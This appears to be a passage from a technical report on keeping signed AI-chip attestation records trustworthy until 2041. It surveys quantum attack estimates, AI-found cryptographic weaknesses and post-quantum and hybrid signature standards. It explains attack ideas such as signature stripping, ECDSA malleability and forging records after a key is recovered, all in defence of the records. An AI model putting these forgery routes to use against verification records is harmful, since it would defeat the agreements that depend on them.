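### Cheaper attacks later in 2026

Publicly available quantum circuits are easy to improve. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes a public contest, launched in late May, to reduce the computing resources needed for elliptic-curve point addition. Entrants edit a shared circuit themselves or have AI coding agents do it. An automatic checker tests each result and scores it by multiplying the number of qubits by the number of Toffoli gates. Guang and colleagues report that the entries have cut this score by 86%.

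Other teams worked out what an attack would require on their own kind of hardware. In September, Häner, Tripier and colleagues (2026), in *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days*, reduced Schrottenloher's circuit to about 40 million Toffoli gates and fitted it to a trapped-ion machine of the kind their employer, IonQ, wants to build. In October, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, did the same for cat qubits, which the company Alice & Bob specialises in. Cat qubits are superconducting circuits that strongly suppress bit-flip errors, so error correction can concentrate on phase errors.

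Estimates of the number of physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048 fell from about a billion in 2010 to a million in 2025, according to *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026), which proposes a machine with half a million atoms in linked modules. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) lowers the estimate to below 100,000 by using error-correcting codes that fit more logical qubits into the same hardware.

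| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Time | Demanding assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, March | 256-bit curve | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | A very large chip of today's quality |
| Häner and colleagues, September | 256-bit curve | 19,397 | 25.7 days | A restart when a run fails (63% succeed) |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October | 256-bit curve | 29,588 | About 1 hour | Almost no bit flips |
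| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | 1 month | Each qubit linked to ten others |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Almost no bit flips |

The cat-qubit figures suggest that elliptic-curve and RSA signatures could fail at around the same time, because both attacks need between 1,400 and 1,500 logical qubits. The RSA attack takes much longer because it needs about 7 billion Toffoli gates, compared with 60 million for the elliptic-curve attack. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) compares published estimates and finds that the number of logical qubits needed to attack RSA has fallen from about 6,200 to about 1,400.

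An attacker with an unreliable machine can also split the attack into shorter runs. Guang and colleagues divide the attack on secp256k1 into 102 runs, each with 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million Toffoli gates, and combine the results on an ordinary computer. Each run can tolerate an error rate nearly four times higher than the single-run attack, in which the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates is 57 billion. However, the total quantum computation is almost nine times that of three single-run attacks. A state attacking one root key could accept the extra computation if it were not in a hurry.

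State A might want the keys of 20,000 separate chips, and it could share work between the attacks. The 2023 design needed about 200 million Toffoli gates to attack a single key but 50 million per key when it attacked several together, partly by running the attacks side by side on a larger machine.

### What is known for P-384

The curve estimates in the table are all for a 256-bit curve, but NVIDIA's published attestation scheme uses P-384. The best estimate specifically for 384 bits comes from *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Its circuit needs 1,973 logical qubits, compared with 3,151 in a 2020 design and 3,492 in a 2017 one, but takes longer to run. The paper's formula gives about 55 billion Toffoli gates, which would take around ten days at Google's assumed speed.

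The faster circuits probably extend to P-384 too. Babbush and colleagues give about 4.5 logical qubits per bit of key, and Schrottenloher gives 4.36 plus a smaller term, so P-384 would need 1,700 to 1,800 logical qubits. Schrottenloher's low-qubit circuit for an arbitrary 256-bit curve uses about 106 million Toffoli gates. The number of gates in each point addition grows with the square of the key length, and the number of additions grows with the key length, so a key 1.5 times as long needs about 3.4 times as many gates. P-384 would therefore take about 360 million gates, or about an hour and a half at 15 microseconds per gate.

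If physical qubits grow in proportion to logical ones, Google's estimate of 500,000 physical qubits rises to 750,000 for P-384, plus some extra because a longer run needs better error correction. This extrapolation is rough, and a proper design could need considerably more or fewer. *Benchmarking the quantum cryptanalysis of symmetric, public-key and hash-based cryptographic schemes* (2019) put the number needed to break P-384 in a day at 227 million, about 300 times as many. If the host processor signs its part of the record with a 256-bit curve, that part will probably fail first.

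### The machines of late 2026

*A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) reports a calculation on 70 error-corrected logical qubits in autumn 2026. Google's smaller circuit needs about 17 times as many logical qubits.

Counts of logical qubits can mislead because some logical qubits are much better than others. The company Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms, but Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, points out that its code detects errors but can't correct them. Such a machine must discard a run when it finds an error. This works for short calculations, but a run of 40 million Toffoli gates would almost never finish. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) describes an experiment by Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase that used 12 logical qubits on 97 physical ones, with 2,132 physical two-qubit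 gates. The researchers said they had not established fault tolerance for the whole computation.

Error rates have improved faster than size. Ivezic (2026) reports in *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios* that Quantinuum's trapped-ion machine, Helios, reduced logical errors about 12-fold on average with each step up in its error-correcting code. Hughes (2026), in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, gives the resulting failure rate as 0.0005%, or one in 200,000. The attack needs a rate below one in 57 billion, about 285,000 times lower. If every further step brought another 12-fold reduction, six steps would cover that gap. This comparison is approximate because the two rates may not count exactly the same operations. Each step also takes more physical qubits per logical qubit. Ivezic considers speed the main constraint on Helios now.

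A quantum break before 2028 therefore looks unlikely, at least with the machines companies have shown publicly. A break by 2041 is harder to rule out, because that is fifteen years away and the estimated number of physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048 fell a thousandfold in the fifteen years to 2025. Pappalardo and colleagues expect machines to be able to attempt to break RSA-2048 "in a few years", though most of the team works for a company that is trying to build such a machine.

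The same team proposes an easier test that could serve as a warning, a 512-bit discrete logarithm problem that ordinary computers can already solve. A quantum computer would need about 208 logical qubits to solve it, about three times the 70 in the autumn calculation. An archive could treat a public success as a signal to renew its records at once, but a government that wanted to keep its progress secret would not announce one.

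### Costs that the headline figures leave out

The 2025 million-qubit estimate for RSA-2048 assumes that every qubit works. Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, criticises this assumption, citing results from IBM hardware on the penalty from defective qubits. Real chips have some faulty qubits, and working around them requires extra qubits or weakens the error correction. If 1% of qubits were faulty, a 500,000-qubit chip would have 5,000 faulty qubits. Google's elliptic-curve estimate relies on a similar chip layout, so the objection probably applies to it too.

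Moving data around the machine also takes qubits. *Resource analysis of Shor's elliptic curve algorithm with an improved quantum adder* (2025) allows for a two-dimensional layout and estimates about 4,300 logical qubits for the 256-bit curve P-256. Layout explains only part of the difference from Google's 1,200, because the paper also uses faster arithmetic that needs more qubits.

The designs with the fewest qubits generally depend on the strongest assumptions. Cat qubits would have to go about 100 years between bit flips to factor RSA-2048 as the table describes, far beyond anything measured so far. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that the attack would need about 45,000 qubits instead of 23,000 if the qubits went only an hour between flips. Babbush and colleagues doubt that Pinnacle's densely linked chip would be easier to build than their own larger, simpler one. They also note that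 Pinnacle's codes still lack efficient decoders, the programs that work out which errors have occurred. The trapped-ion design has a 63% success rate, so an attacker should expect to spend about 41 days on each key rather than 26.

These criticisms are good reasons to expect that the first working attack will need a larger machine and come later than the headline figures imply, but they are weaker reasons for an archive to wait. Relaxing the cat-qubit assumption doubles the size of the machine, but better circuits and codes made Google's figure about 20 times smaller than the 2023 figure. Published figures may also lag behind the best private ones, since Babbush and colleagues now think researchers should stop publishing the details of improved attacks.

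### Mathematical weaknesses found with AI

A mathematical break wouldn't require a new machine. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency (NSA) still told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography.

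Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had reported them to the US government. According to the companies, the weaknesses are part of the underlying mathematics and so have always existed. The companies also say that the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards, aren't an immediate threat to the public, and are unrelated to Anthropic's recent work on lattices, which the next section covers. Both companies moved up the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

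The statement doesn't name the algorithms, describe the methods or give exact dates for the discoveries. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the weaknesses concern signatures, encryption or both, or how much easier they make an attack. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, had already told reporters that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would involve a quantum computer.

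Some people have tried to infer from the official advice which algorithms are affected. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, telling organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. In its guidance, the NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't move yet, and doesn't say that any of the algorithms it wants removed are broken. Prince was being cautious and the NSA was instructing its own contractors, so neither statement shows that ECDSA, RSA signatures or any other particular signature scheme is affected.

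Whitehouse said he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and that it would remain "the domain of national security". That is reassuring for bank customers but less so for an agreement between State A and State B, because either state might be able to exploit it.

The missing dates could become a problem if a future disclosure showed that one of these weaknesses allowed forgery, because anyone judging an old record would need to know when forgery first became possible. Even exact dates from the two companies would give only the latest possible date, since another laboratory or intelligence service might have found the same weakness earlier.

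### The 2026 factoring records

Researchers test factoring methods on the RSA challenge numbers, which are public products of two large primes. The record for the largest one factored had been 829 bits since 2020, and researchers broke it twice in September 2026. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum, 2026) reports that Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with its AI agent Devin, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs, and the researchers used otherwise idle machines.

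The September factoring records came from better engineering rather than a new factoring method. By the standard formula for the best published method, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one, and a 2,048-bit number takes about 35 billion times as much as the 896-bit one. Weis considers 1,024-bit keys vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of GPUs. An archive should treat its 1,024-bit RSA signatures as already doubtful, but the September records are not a reason to doubt 2,048-bit ones.

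Elliptic curves give less warning of this kind. The best published attack for ordinary computers takes about 2¹⁹² steps on P-384, so breaking a much smaller curve would be weak evidence of how close P-384 is to failing. If new mathematics led to a break, the first useful attack made public might be a complete one.

### Mosca's inequality for secrets

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple rule for deciding when to start replacing encryption. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years it will take to move to new encryption, and z the number of years until someone can break the old kind. There will be trouble if

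x + y > z.

The last message under the old encryption is sent after y years and has to stay secret for another x years. If the encryption is broken before then, someone who stored the message can read it while it should still be secret.

Suppose State A's training transcripts must stay secret for 13 years (x = 13), it replaces its encryption between 2028 and 2032 (y = 4), and a quantum computer breaks the old encryption in 2035, seven years after the replacement starts (z = 7). Then x + y is 17, well above z. A transcript sent in 2028 becomes readable six years too early, and one sent under the old encryption in 2032 becomes readable ten years too early. Faster migration would protect later transcripts but not the one from 2028.

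### Why signatures follow a different rule

A signed record also has to last from 2028 to 2041, but its owner can still protect it after signing. Let r be the number of years before the archive renews the record, for example with a timestamp that doesn't depend on the signature scheme about to fail. A record signed before the break is in trouble only if

x > z and r > z.

In other words, someone must still need the record after the break, and the archive must have failed to renew it in time.

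| A record signed in 2028 and needed in 2041 | x | r | z | Result in 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewed in 2031, break in 2035 | 13 | 3 | 7 | The renewal still shows that the record predates the break |
| Renewed in 2037, break in 2035 | 13 | 9 | 7 | The record could be a forgery from 2035 to 2037 |
| Never renewed, break in 2035 | 13 | None | 7 | The record could be a forgery from any time since 2035 |
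| Never renewed, break in 2043 | 13 | None | 15 | The original signature still holds |

In the first case, the chip's signature only has to resist forgery until 2031, when the archive fixes the record's contents. The renewal then has to protect the record until 2041, and the archive has to renew again before that protection weakens if it won't last that long. A timestamp signed with another elliptic-curve key would fail in 2035 along with the chip's signature.

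The migration time y still matters for new records. If State A's chips kept using elliptic-curve signatures until 2038, reports from 2035 onwards would be doubtful from the day the chips signed them. A timestamp added an hour later wouldn't help, because someone could have forged the report within that hour.

The hardest number to estimate is z, because the first forger may keep the ability secret. If State B could forge signatures from 2033 and the public found out in 2035, a renewal in 2034 would look timely but come a year too late. A record that relies on several signature schemes has several values of z, and a cautious archive would use the smallest.

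State A can't control z, but it could reduce r to less than a day by hashing each day's reports in 2028 and depositing the hash abroad the same evening. It would then matter much less whether the break came in 2033 or 2040.

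## Post-quantum signature standards and hybrid signatures

Storing a report's hash abroad protects the report only if the chip's signature was still secure on the day the hash was stored, so new chips need signatures that are likely to stay secure longer than RSA and elliptic curves. NIST published two suitable schemes in August 2024 and is working on a third. A chip can also sign each report with two different schemes, in case one of them is broken.

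### The August 2024 standards

FIPS 203, one of three standards NIST released together, specifies ML-KEM, which two computers use to agree on a secret encryption key. ML-KEM could protect State A's training transcript on its way to an inspector, but it can't sign a record.

The Federal Register notice (2024) names FIPS 204 and FIPS 205 as signature standards. FIPS 204 specifies ML-DSA, formerly CRYSTALS-Dilithium. Its security depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. FIPS 205 specifies SLH-DSA, formerly SPHINCS+, which uses only hash functions.

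Both standards are in force. NIST's web page for FIPS 204, the *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024), has listed minor errors in the standard since February 2026, and a later revision will correct them. An archive should keep a copy of the version its chips followed.

### How ML-DSA signs a report

A toy version of ML-DSA replaces its large tables of numbers with single numbers. All arithmetic is modulo 1,000, so only the last three digits are kept. The signer has two small secret numbers between −3 and 3, s = 3 and e = 2. The public key consists of A = 417 and t = As + e. Since 417 × 3 + 2 = 1,253, t is 253.

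To sign a report, the signer first picks a random mask y between −20 and 20, computes Ay, and keeps only the hundreds digit as the commitment. With y = 14, the product is 5,838, which leaves 838, so the commitment is 8. The signer then hashes the report together with the commitment and turns the result into a challenge c between −2 and 2. If c is 1, the response is z = y + cs = 14 + 3 = 17.

The signer may release a response only if it is between −14 and 14, so this attempt fails and the signer starts again with y = 7. Ay is now 2,919, which leaves a remainder of 919 and gives a commitment of 9. If the new challenge is 2, the response is 7 + 2 × 3 = 13, which is in range, and the signature is the pair (2, 13).

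The checker computes Az − ct, which is 417 × 13 − 2 × 253 = 4,915. This leaves 915, so the hundreds digit is 9. Hashing the report with 9 gives the challenge 2 again, so the signature passes. The method works because Az − ct equals Ay − ce. Here that is 919 − 4, and subtracting such a small number rarely changes the hundreds digit. When it might, the signer starts again.

Without the rejection step, signatures would gradually reveal the secret. The product cs always lies between −6 and 6, and the mask can't exceed 20, so a response of 26 to the challenge 2 would show that cs was 6 and s was 3. Responses between −14 and 14 are all equally likely whatever the secret is, because exactly one permitted mask leads to each of them for each possible value of cs.

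A forger could pick the response z and challenge c first and compute the resulting commitment, but the forgery would work only if hashing the report with that commitment produced the same c. Getting a match is easy with five possible challenges but infeasible with the roughly 2²⁵⁷ in ML-DSA-87, the strongest of the standard's three versions.

An attacker could also search for the secret s. In the toy version, s has seven possible values, and 3 is the only one for which 417s is within 3 of the public value 253. In ML-DSA-87, s consists of 1,792 numbers between −2 and 2, which gives about 10¹²⁵² combinations. If t were exactly As, school algebra would find s quickly. The small errors in e prevent this, and nobody has found a repeating pattern that Shor's algorithm could use to find s.

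ML-DSA-87 works modulo 8,380,417, and its matrix A is an 8 by 7 table of polynomials with 256 coefficients each. Each polynomial represents a block of 65,536 numbers, because each column of the block can be computed from the one before. This structure makes ML-DSA much smaller and faster than a scheme with random blocks, but it also gives attackers something to exploit. Signing with ML-DSA-87 takes about four attempts on average.

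### How SLH-DSA signs with hashes alone

SLH-DSA is built from keys that can safely sign only once. To make a simple one, the signer picks a random secret, hashes it 15 times in a row and publishes the final value. To sign the digit 9, the signer reveals the value after nine hashes. The verifier hashes it six more times and checks that the result matches the published value.

Anyone who sees this signature can hash once more and claim that the signer signed 10. To prevent this, the signer also signs a checksum, the sum of 15 minus each message digit. Changing a 9 to a 10 lowers the checksum, so at least one checksum digit falls, and the forger would have to run a hash backwards to sign the smaller digit. In SLH-DSA-192s, one of the middle-strength versions, a one-time key has 51 of these chains, one for each of the 48 message digits and three checksum digits.

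If the signer used the same chain for a 9 and later for a 4, every value from 4 upwards would be public. The signer therefore needs many one-time keys and a short public key that covers all of them. A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes whose top value (the root) commits to everything beneath it, provides this. With four keys, the signer hashes each one, hashes the results in pairs, then hashes the two pair values together to get the root. To show that the third key belongs to the tree, the signer supplies the fourth key's hash and the value for the first pair, which let the checker recompute the root.

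Each tree in SLH-DSA-192s holds 512 one-time keys, so nine hashes link a key to its root. The trees form seven layers, and keys in one layer sign the roots of the trees in the layer below. The bottom layer has 512⁷, or about 9 × 10¹⁸, one-time keys. The signer derives each key from a short seed when needed.

The signer chooses a position using a randomised hash of the report and doesn't have to record which positions it has used. Two reports could land on the same position by chance, so each position has a key that tolerates some reuse. The key consists of 17 sets of 16,384 secret values, and signing a report reveals one value from each set. After two reports have been signed at the same position, a third report there would have about one chance in 2²²¹ of needing only values already revealed.

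Forging an SLH-DSA signature would require breaking its underlying hash function, which quantum computers barely weaken. An attestation record already relies on a hash function for its firmware measurements, so SLH-DSA adds almost no new security assumptions.

### Firmware signatures and FN-DSA

NIST had approved two simpler hash-based schemes, LMS and XMSS, before the 2024 standards. They also put one-time keys in a tree, but the signer has to keep track of which keys it has used. This makes the schemes stateful and their signatures much smaller. Both remain NIST-approved, and the NSA recommends them for signing firmware. A chip maker signs only a few firmware releases a year in one well-guarded place, so tracking the used keys is manageable.

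Stateful schemes are a better fit for the maker's keys than for keys on State A's chips. A chip that signs hourly reports would have to preserve its counter through every reset, and its owner may want the counter to fail. If State A could restore an old counter value, the chip would sign two reports with the same one-time key, and the values revealed might be enough to forge a third.

FN-DSA, a second lattice scheme, has far smaller signatures than ML-DSA. It will become FIPS 206, but it was not yet a final standard at the end of November 2026. In a September 2025 talk, *FIPS 206 Status Update*, Perlner described the first public draft as "basically written, awaiting approval". wolfSSL, a cryptographic software company, reported in an undated notice, *wolfCrypt Now Supports Native Falcon anticipating FN-DSA Standardization*, that NIST had still not released that draft some time after the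 talk. In *FN-DSA for JOSE and COSE*, Prorock, Steele and Tschofenig (2025) expected the standard in late 2026 or early 2027.

FN-DSA is also harder to implement safely. Perlner's talk covers difficulties with floating-point arithmetic, and Project Eleven's *FN-DSA*, an entry in a registry of post-quantum algorithms, rates the risk of side-channel attacks as high. These attacks infer a key from a chip's timing, power use or other physical behaviour. The registry rates the risk for ML-DSA as medium. State A would have its chips in its own building for years, so this difference could matter more than a few kilobytes per signature.

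### Key and signature sizes

The table uses the registry's figures for FN-DSA and those in Project Eleven's *ML-DSA*. The sizes for the hash-based schemes follow from the parameters in their standards.

| Scheme | Security depends on | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | NIST status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA on P-384 | Elliptic curves | 96 | 96 | Final, vulnerable to quantum attack |
| ML-DSA-44 | Structured lattices | 1,312 | 2,420 | Final |
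| ML-DSA-65 | Structured lattices | 1,952 | 3,309 | Final |
| ML-DSA-87 | Structured lattices | 2,592 | 4,627 | Final |
| FN-DSA-512 | Structured lattices | 897 | 666 | In development |
| FN-DSA-1024 | Structured lattices | 1,793 | 1,280 | In development |
| SLH-DSA-128s | Hashes | 32 | 7,856 | Final |
| SLH-DSA-192s | Hashes | 48 | 16,224 | Final |
| SLH-DSA-192f | Hashes | 48 | 35,664 | Final |
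| SLH-DSA-256s | Hashes | 64 | 29,792 | Final |
| LMS (about a million signatures, 24-byte hashes) | Hashes | 48 | 1,140 | Final |

In SLH-DSA names, s stands for small and f for fast. The f versions sign faster, but their signatures are about twice as long. ML-DSA-65 and SLH-DSA-192s come closest to the strength that P-384 has against ordinary computers. An ML-DSA-87 signature is 48 times as long as a P-384 signature, and longer than the 64 measurements in an NVIDIA report combined.

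### Anthropic's November 2026 lattice results

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published several papers on lattice cryptography that it had produced with unreleased Claude models. One describes a quantum algorithm for some of the structured-lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic had shared drafts two weeks earlier with the US government and independent cryptographers. Some of these cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 experts from universities and industry, which issued an assessment the day the papers came out.

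According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows far more slowly than exponential time. The important quantity is n, the number of coefficients in each polynomial. With the number of polynomials fixed, the algorithm takes about

n^(c log₂ n)

steps, where c is a constant. When n is 1,024 this comes to 2 to the power 100c, and when n is 2,048 it comes to 2 to the power 121c. An exponential attack that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps at the first size would take about 2²⁰⁰ at the second. Cryptographers had believed that quantum attacks on these problems took exponential time, so making n larger buys much less quantum security than they thought.

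ML-DSA uses polynomials with 256 coefficients, for which the formula gives 2⁶⁴ᶜ. CIRG used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate how many quantum operations it would need, and found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would fall far short of breaking ML-DSA-44, the weakest version. If the formula accounted for all of those operations, c would have to be well over 15, whereas a value of 1 would be alarming. The attack is therefore much slower than earlier ones, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. For comparison, breaking P-384 would probably take only about 2²⁸ Toffoli gates.

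Larger versions of ML-DSA use more polynomials but keep n at 256. The exponent in the full formula also grows with the number of polynomials, so ML-DSA-87 should resist this attack better than ML-DSA-44. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack needs an extremely large n to be worthwhile. The standardised schemes use 256, except FN-DSA, which uses 512 or 1,024. Whether such an attack succeeds also depends strongly on the modulus and the size of the errors.

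Ryan, of the security firm Trail of Bits, advises organisations that already use ML-DSA to do nothing for now, because a mistake made while rushing to replace keys is a greater danger. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. CIRG also wants the transition to continue, but it expects the attack to improve in the near future. It recommends that users choose the highest security level they can support and consider combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic has become somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run, although it still counts them among the strongest public-key algorithms available.

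CIRG's advice makes more sense than Ryan's for attestation records, because State A's 2028 reports will still carry their original signatures in 2041.

HAWK, a lattice signature scheme, is an earlier example of a theoretical weakness becoming a serious one. It was one of nine candidates in the latest round of NIST's search for additional signature standards. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that a certain extra symmetry in its lattices would make the key much easier to recover, by roughly halving the dimension of the problem. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they said at the time that their work did not affect HAWK. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, later found that symmetry. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced the attack in July, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme.

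Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, sees the discovery as good news because the evaluation process caught the flaw before HAWK became a standard. That is fair, and ML-DSA has had much more scrutiny than HAWK. But the people who evaluated ML-DSA before 2024 didn't have tools like Mythos, and a chip maker can't withdraw a signature scheme from reports its chips have already signed.

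None of this affects SLH-DSA, which relies on hash functions. These lack the algebraic structure that the new attack exploits in structured lattices. Three of Anthropic's other papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, but NIST has no signature standard that uses them. NIST's backup standard, HQC, relies on different mathematics, but like ML-KEM it is only for key exchange. CIRG mentions separate progress on attacking structured lattices with ordinary computers. These attacks build on an OpenAI result in complexity theory and run in slightly less than exponential time. For now, SLH-DSA is the natural fallback for designers who worry about lattices.

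### What counts as a hybrid signature

A hybrid signature is two signatures of different kinds on the same record, both of which must verify. The IETF, an internet standards body, uses a narrower term, "PQ/T hybrid", for a combination of at least one post-quantum scheme and at least one traditional one. ECDSA with ML-DSA meets both definitions, while ML-DSA with SLH-DSA meets only the broader one. The second pair may still be more useful for long-lived records.

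The rule that both must verify is essential. Suppose that State A's chips sign with ECDSA and ML-DSA. There are four possibilities for a forger in 2041:

| Schemes the forger can break | Verifier requires both signatures | Verifier accepts either signature |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Forgery fails | Forgery fails |
| ECDSA only | Forgery fails because of ML-DSA | Forger signs with ECDSA alone |
| ML-DSA only | Forgery fails because of ECDSA | Forger signs with ML-DSA alone |
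| Both | Forgery succeeds | Forgery succeeds |

A verifier who requires both signatures in a hybrid is safe until both schemes are broken, while one who accepts either is safe only until the first break. If ECDSA breaks in 2035 and ML-DSA in 2038, requiring both signatures extends protection from 2035 to 2038. Accepting either signature can make a record easier to forge than if it carried only the stronger one.

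Someone might still adopt the lenient rule because their verification software dates from 2028 and supports only ECDSA, and they would rather check half a signature than reject every new chip. By 2041 the opposite problem is more likely, since a court might struggle to find working software for an abandoned scheme. The strict rule would then make a genuine record unverifiable, so the archive should store the verification software and test it periodically.

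### Removing one of the signatures

An attacker may be able to remove one signature and pass off the rest as a complete record. The IETF's *PQ Composite ML-DSA* (2024) calls this a stripping attack and defines it as an undetectable downgrade to a subset of the original algorithms. For example, State A could recover a chip's ECDSA key in 2036, write a workload log that shows less computation, and sign it with ECDSA alone. It could then claim that the chip was an older model that never supported ML-DSA.

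Composite signatures treat ECDSA and a post-quantum scheme as one algorithm, with one combined public key and one combined signature. Before signing, the chip prefixes the report with a label naming the combination. This makes it harder to extract the genuine ECDSA signature and present it alone, because an ordinary ECDSA verifier wouldn't include the label and the check would fail.

The label doesn't stop someone who has the ECDSA key from signing a new report without the label. To prevent this, the chip's certificate has to state that the two keys are valid only together. That certificate and every certificate above it also need hybrid signatures. If NVIDIA's root key used only ECDSA, an attacker who recovered it could issue the chip a new certificate with ECDSA alone, bypassing the hybrid signatures lower in the chain. Verifiers also need a reliable list of which chip models sign with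 both schemes.

The ECDSA part has another weakness, which anyone can exploit without the private key. If (r, s) is a valid signature, so is (r, n − s), because the verifier then computes the mirror image of the point kG, which has the same x-coordinate. Substituting the second signature changes the signed file's hash but not the report. This could cause confusion in an archive that identifies signed reports by their hashes, because two different files would both pass as the original.

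*Hybrid Digital Signatures with Strong Unforgeability* (Prabel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to prevent this. The chip first signs the report with ECDSA, then creates a second signature that covers both the report and the ECDSA signature, so any change to the first signature invalidates the second. The protection lasts as long as nobody can produce a new version of the second signature, even for a report the chip has signed.

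The IETF's *PQC Signature Migration Guidance* (2025) describes an alternative that works with existing certificate formats, in which the maker gives each chip two ordinary certificates, one for each scheme. In an archive, one of two separate certificates is easier to lose or remove than half of a composite one. Each report should therefore state, in text that both signatures cover, that it needs both.

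### The dispute over requiring hybrids

Government agencies disagree about whether hybrid signatures are worth using. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, recommended them in its 2023 position paper on the post-quantum transition, and Germany's BSI has done the same in its technical guidelines. Both were reluctant to rely on lattice schemes alone because cryptographers have studied them for less time than RSA and elliptic curves, but they considered hash-based signatures mature enough to use alone.

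The NSA, by contrast, said in the 2024 edition of its answers to common questions about its approved algorithms that it was confident in ML-DSA and would not require hybrids for security in the most sensitive US networks. It requires ML-DSA-87, the strongest version, for general use there. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised in 2023 that anyone who does choose a hybrid should treat it as temporary and plan a simple move to post-quantum signatures alone.

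All of these documents predate the November lattice results, and the agencies may revise them. NIST allows hybrids but does not require them. For key exchange, *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) says that NIST's October 2026 transition report confirms a route to certification under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules.

Complexity is the main argument against hybrids. A chip needs two signing circuits or programs, two keys to protect and a rule for combining the signatures, and a mistake in any of these could do more harm than a lattice attack that nobody has found. The IETF's migration guidance warns that composites also mean migrating twice, first from traditional signatures to composites and later to post-quantum signatures alone. Once quantum computers can break ECDSA, the ECDSA half of the signature adds no security. The IETF's *Hybrid Signature Spectrums* calls hybrid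 signatures subtle to design and says that not every system needs them.

The objections to hybrid signatures are weaker for attestation records than for website logins. If new mathematics broke ML-DSA in 2032 and ECDSA held until 2035, a record signed with both would remain sound for three more years, giving the archive time to renew it. A record signed only with ML-DSA would become doubtful at once, perhaps before anyone outside one laboratory knew about the break.

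The weaknesses that AI companies reported in December 2026 also strengthen the case for hybrids, because a designer who uses one doesn't have to guess which signature scheme will fail first. A hybrid would still have its ML-DSA signature if one of these weaknesses turned out to affect ECDSA, and its ECDSA signature would still give temporary protection if someone improved the lattice attack instead.

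An elliptic-curve signature may not add protection for long, though, since quantum computers could break it well before 2041. ML-DSA with SLH-DSA would be a better pair for long-lived records if the hardware can produce both. A forger would then need to break both structured lattices and a hash function, and neither is known to be vulnerable to Shor's algorithm. SLH-DSA alone is simpler and would probably outlast either ML-DSA or ECDSA. The maker could at least use it for the few certificates at the top of the chain, where signature length hardly matters, and have the chips sign their hourly reports with ML-DSA-87 and ECDSA. The certificates at the top would then stay secure if either of the chips' schemes failed.

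### States that trust different standards

State B may not trust a signature scheme that State A's government chose. Such suspicion has a precedent in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the NSA promoted and NIST standardized. Cryptographers showed in 2007 that whoever chose its constants could have built in a back door, and NIST withdrew it in 2014 after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had done so. ML-DSA gives less reason for suspicion, since a mostly European team designed it and cryptographers from many countries examined it in public. A government that wanted to reject a damaging record could still say that American intelligence had found a weakness in the scheme and kept it secret.

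China is choosing its own post-quantum algorithms. Its current signature standard, SM2, uses a 256-bit elliptic curve, which makes it as vulnerable to Shor's algorithm as ECDSA. In February 2025, China's Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards invited proposals from around the world for new public-key algorithms, hash functions and ciphers. NIST took almost eight years to go from a similar call to finished standards. At that pace, Chinese standards would arrive around 2033, too late for chips that sign reports in 2028, although China can move faster by building on public research. South Korea also ran a competition and selected two signature schemes of its own in January 2025.

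Two states that trust different schemes could require both signatures on every record. Suppose State A and State B each secretly know how to break the scheme they promote. Neither can forge a record alone, because it would also have to break the other's scheme. Repudiation is also harder, because to call a record from its own chips a forgery, State A would have to argue that State B broke both schemes, including the one State A recommended.

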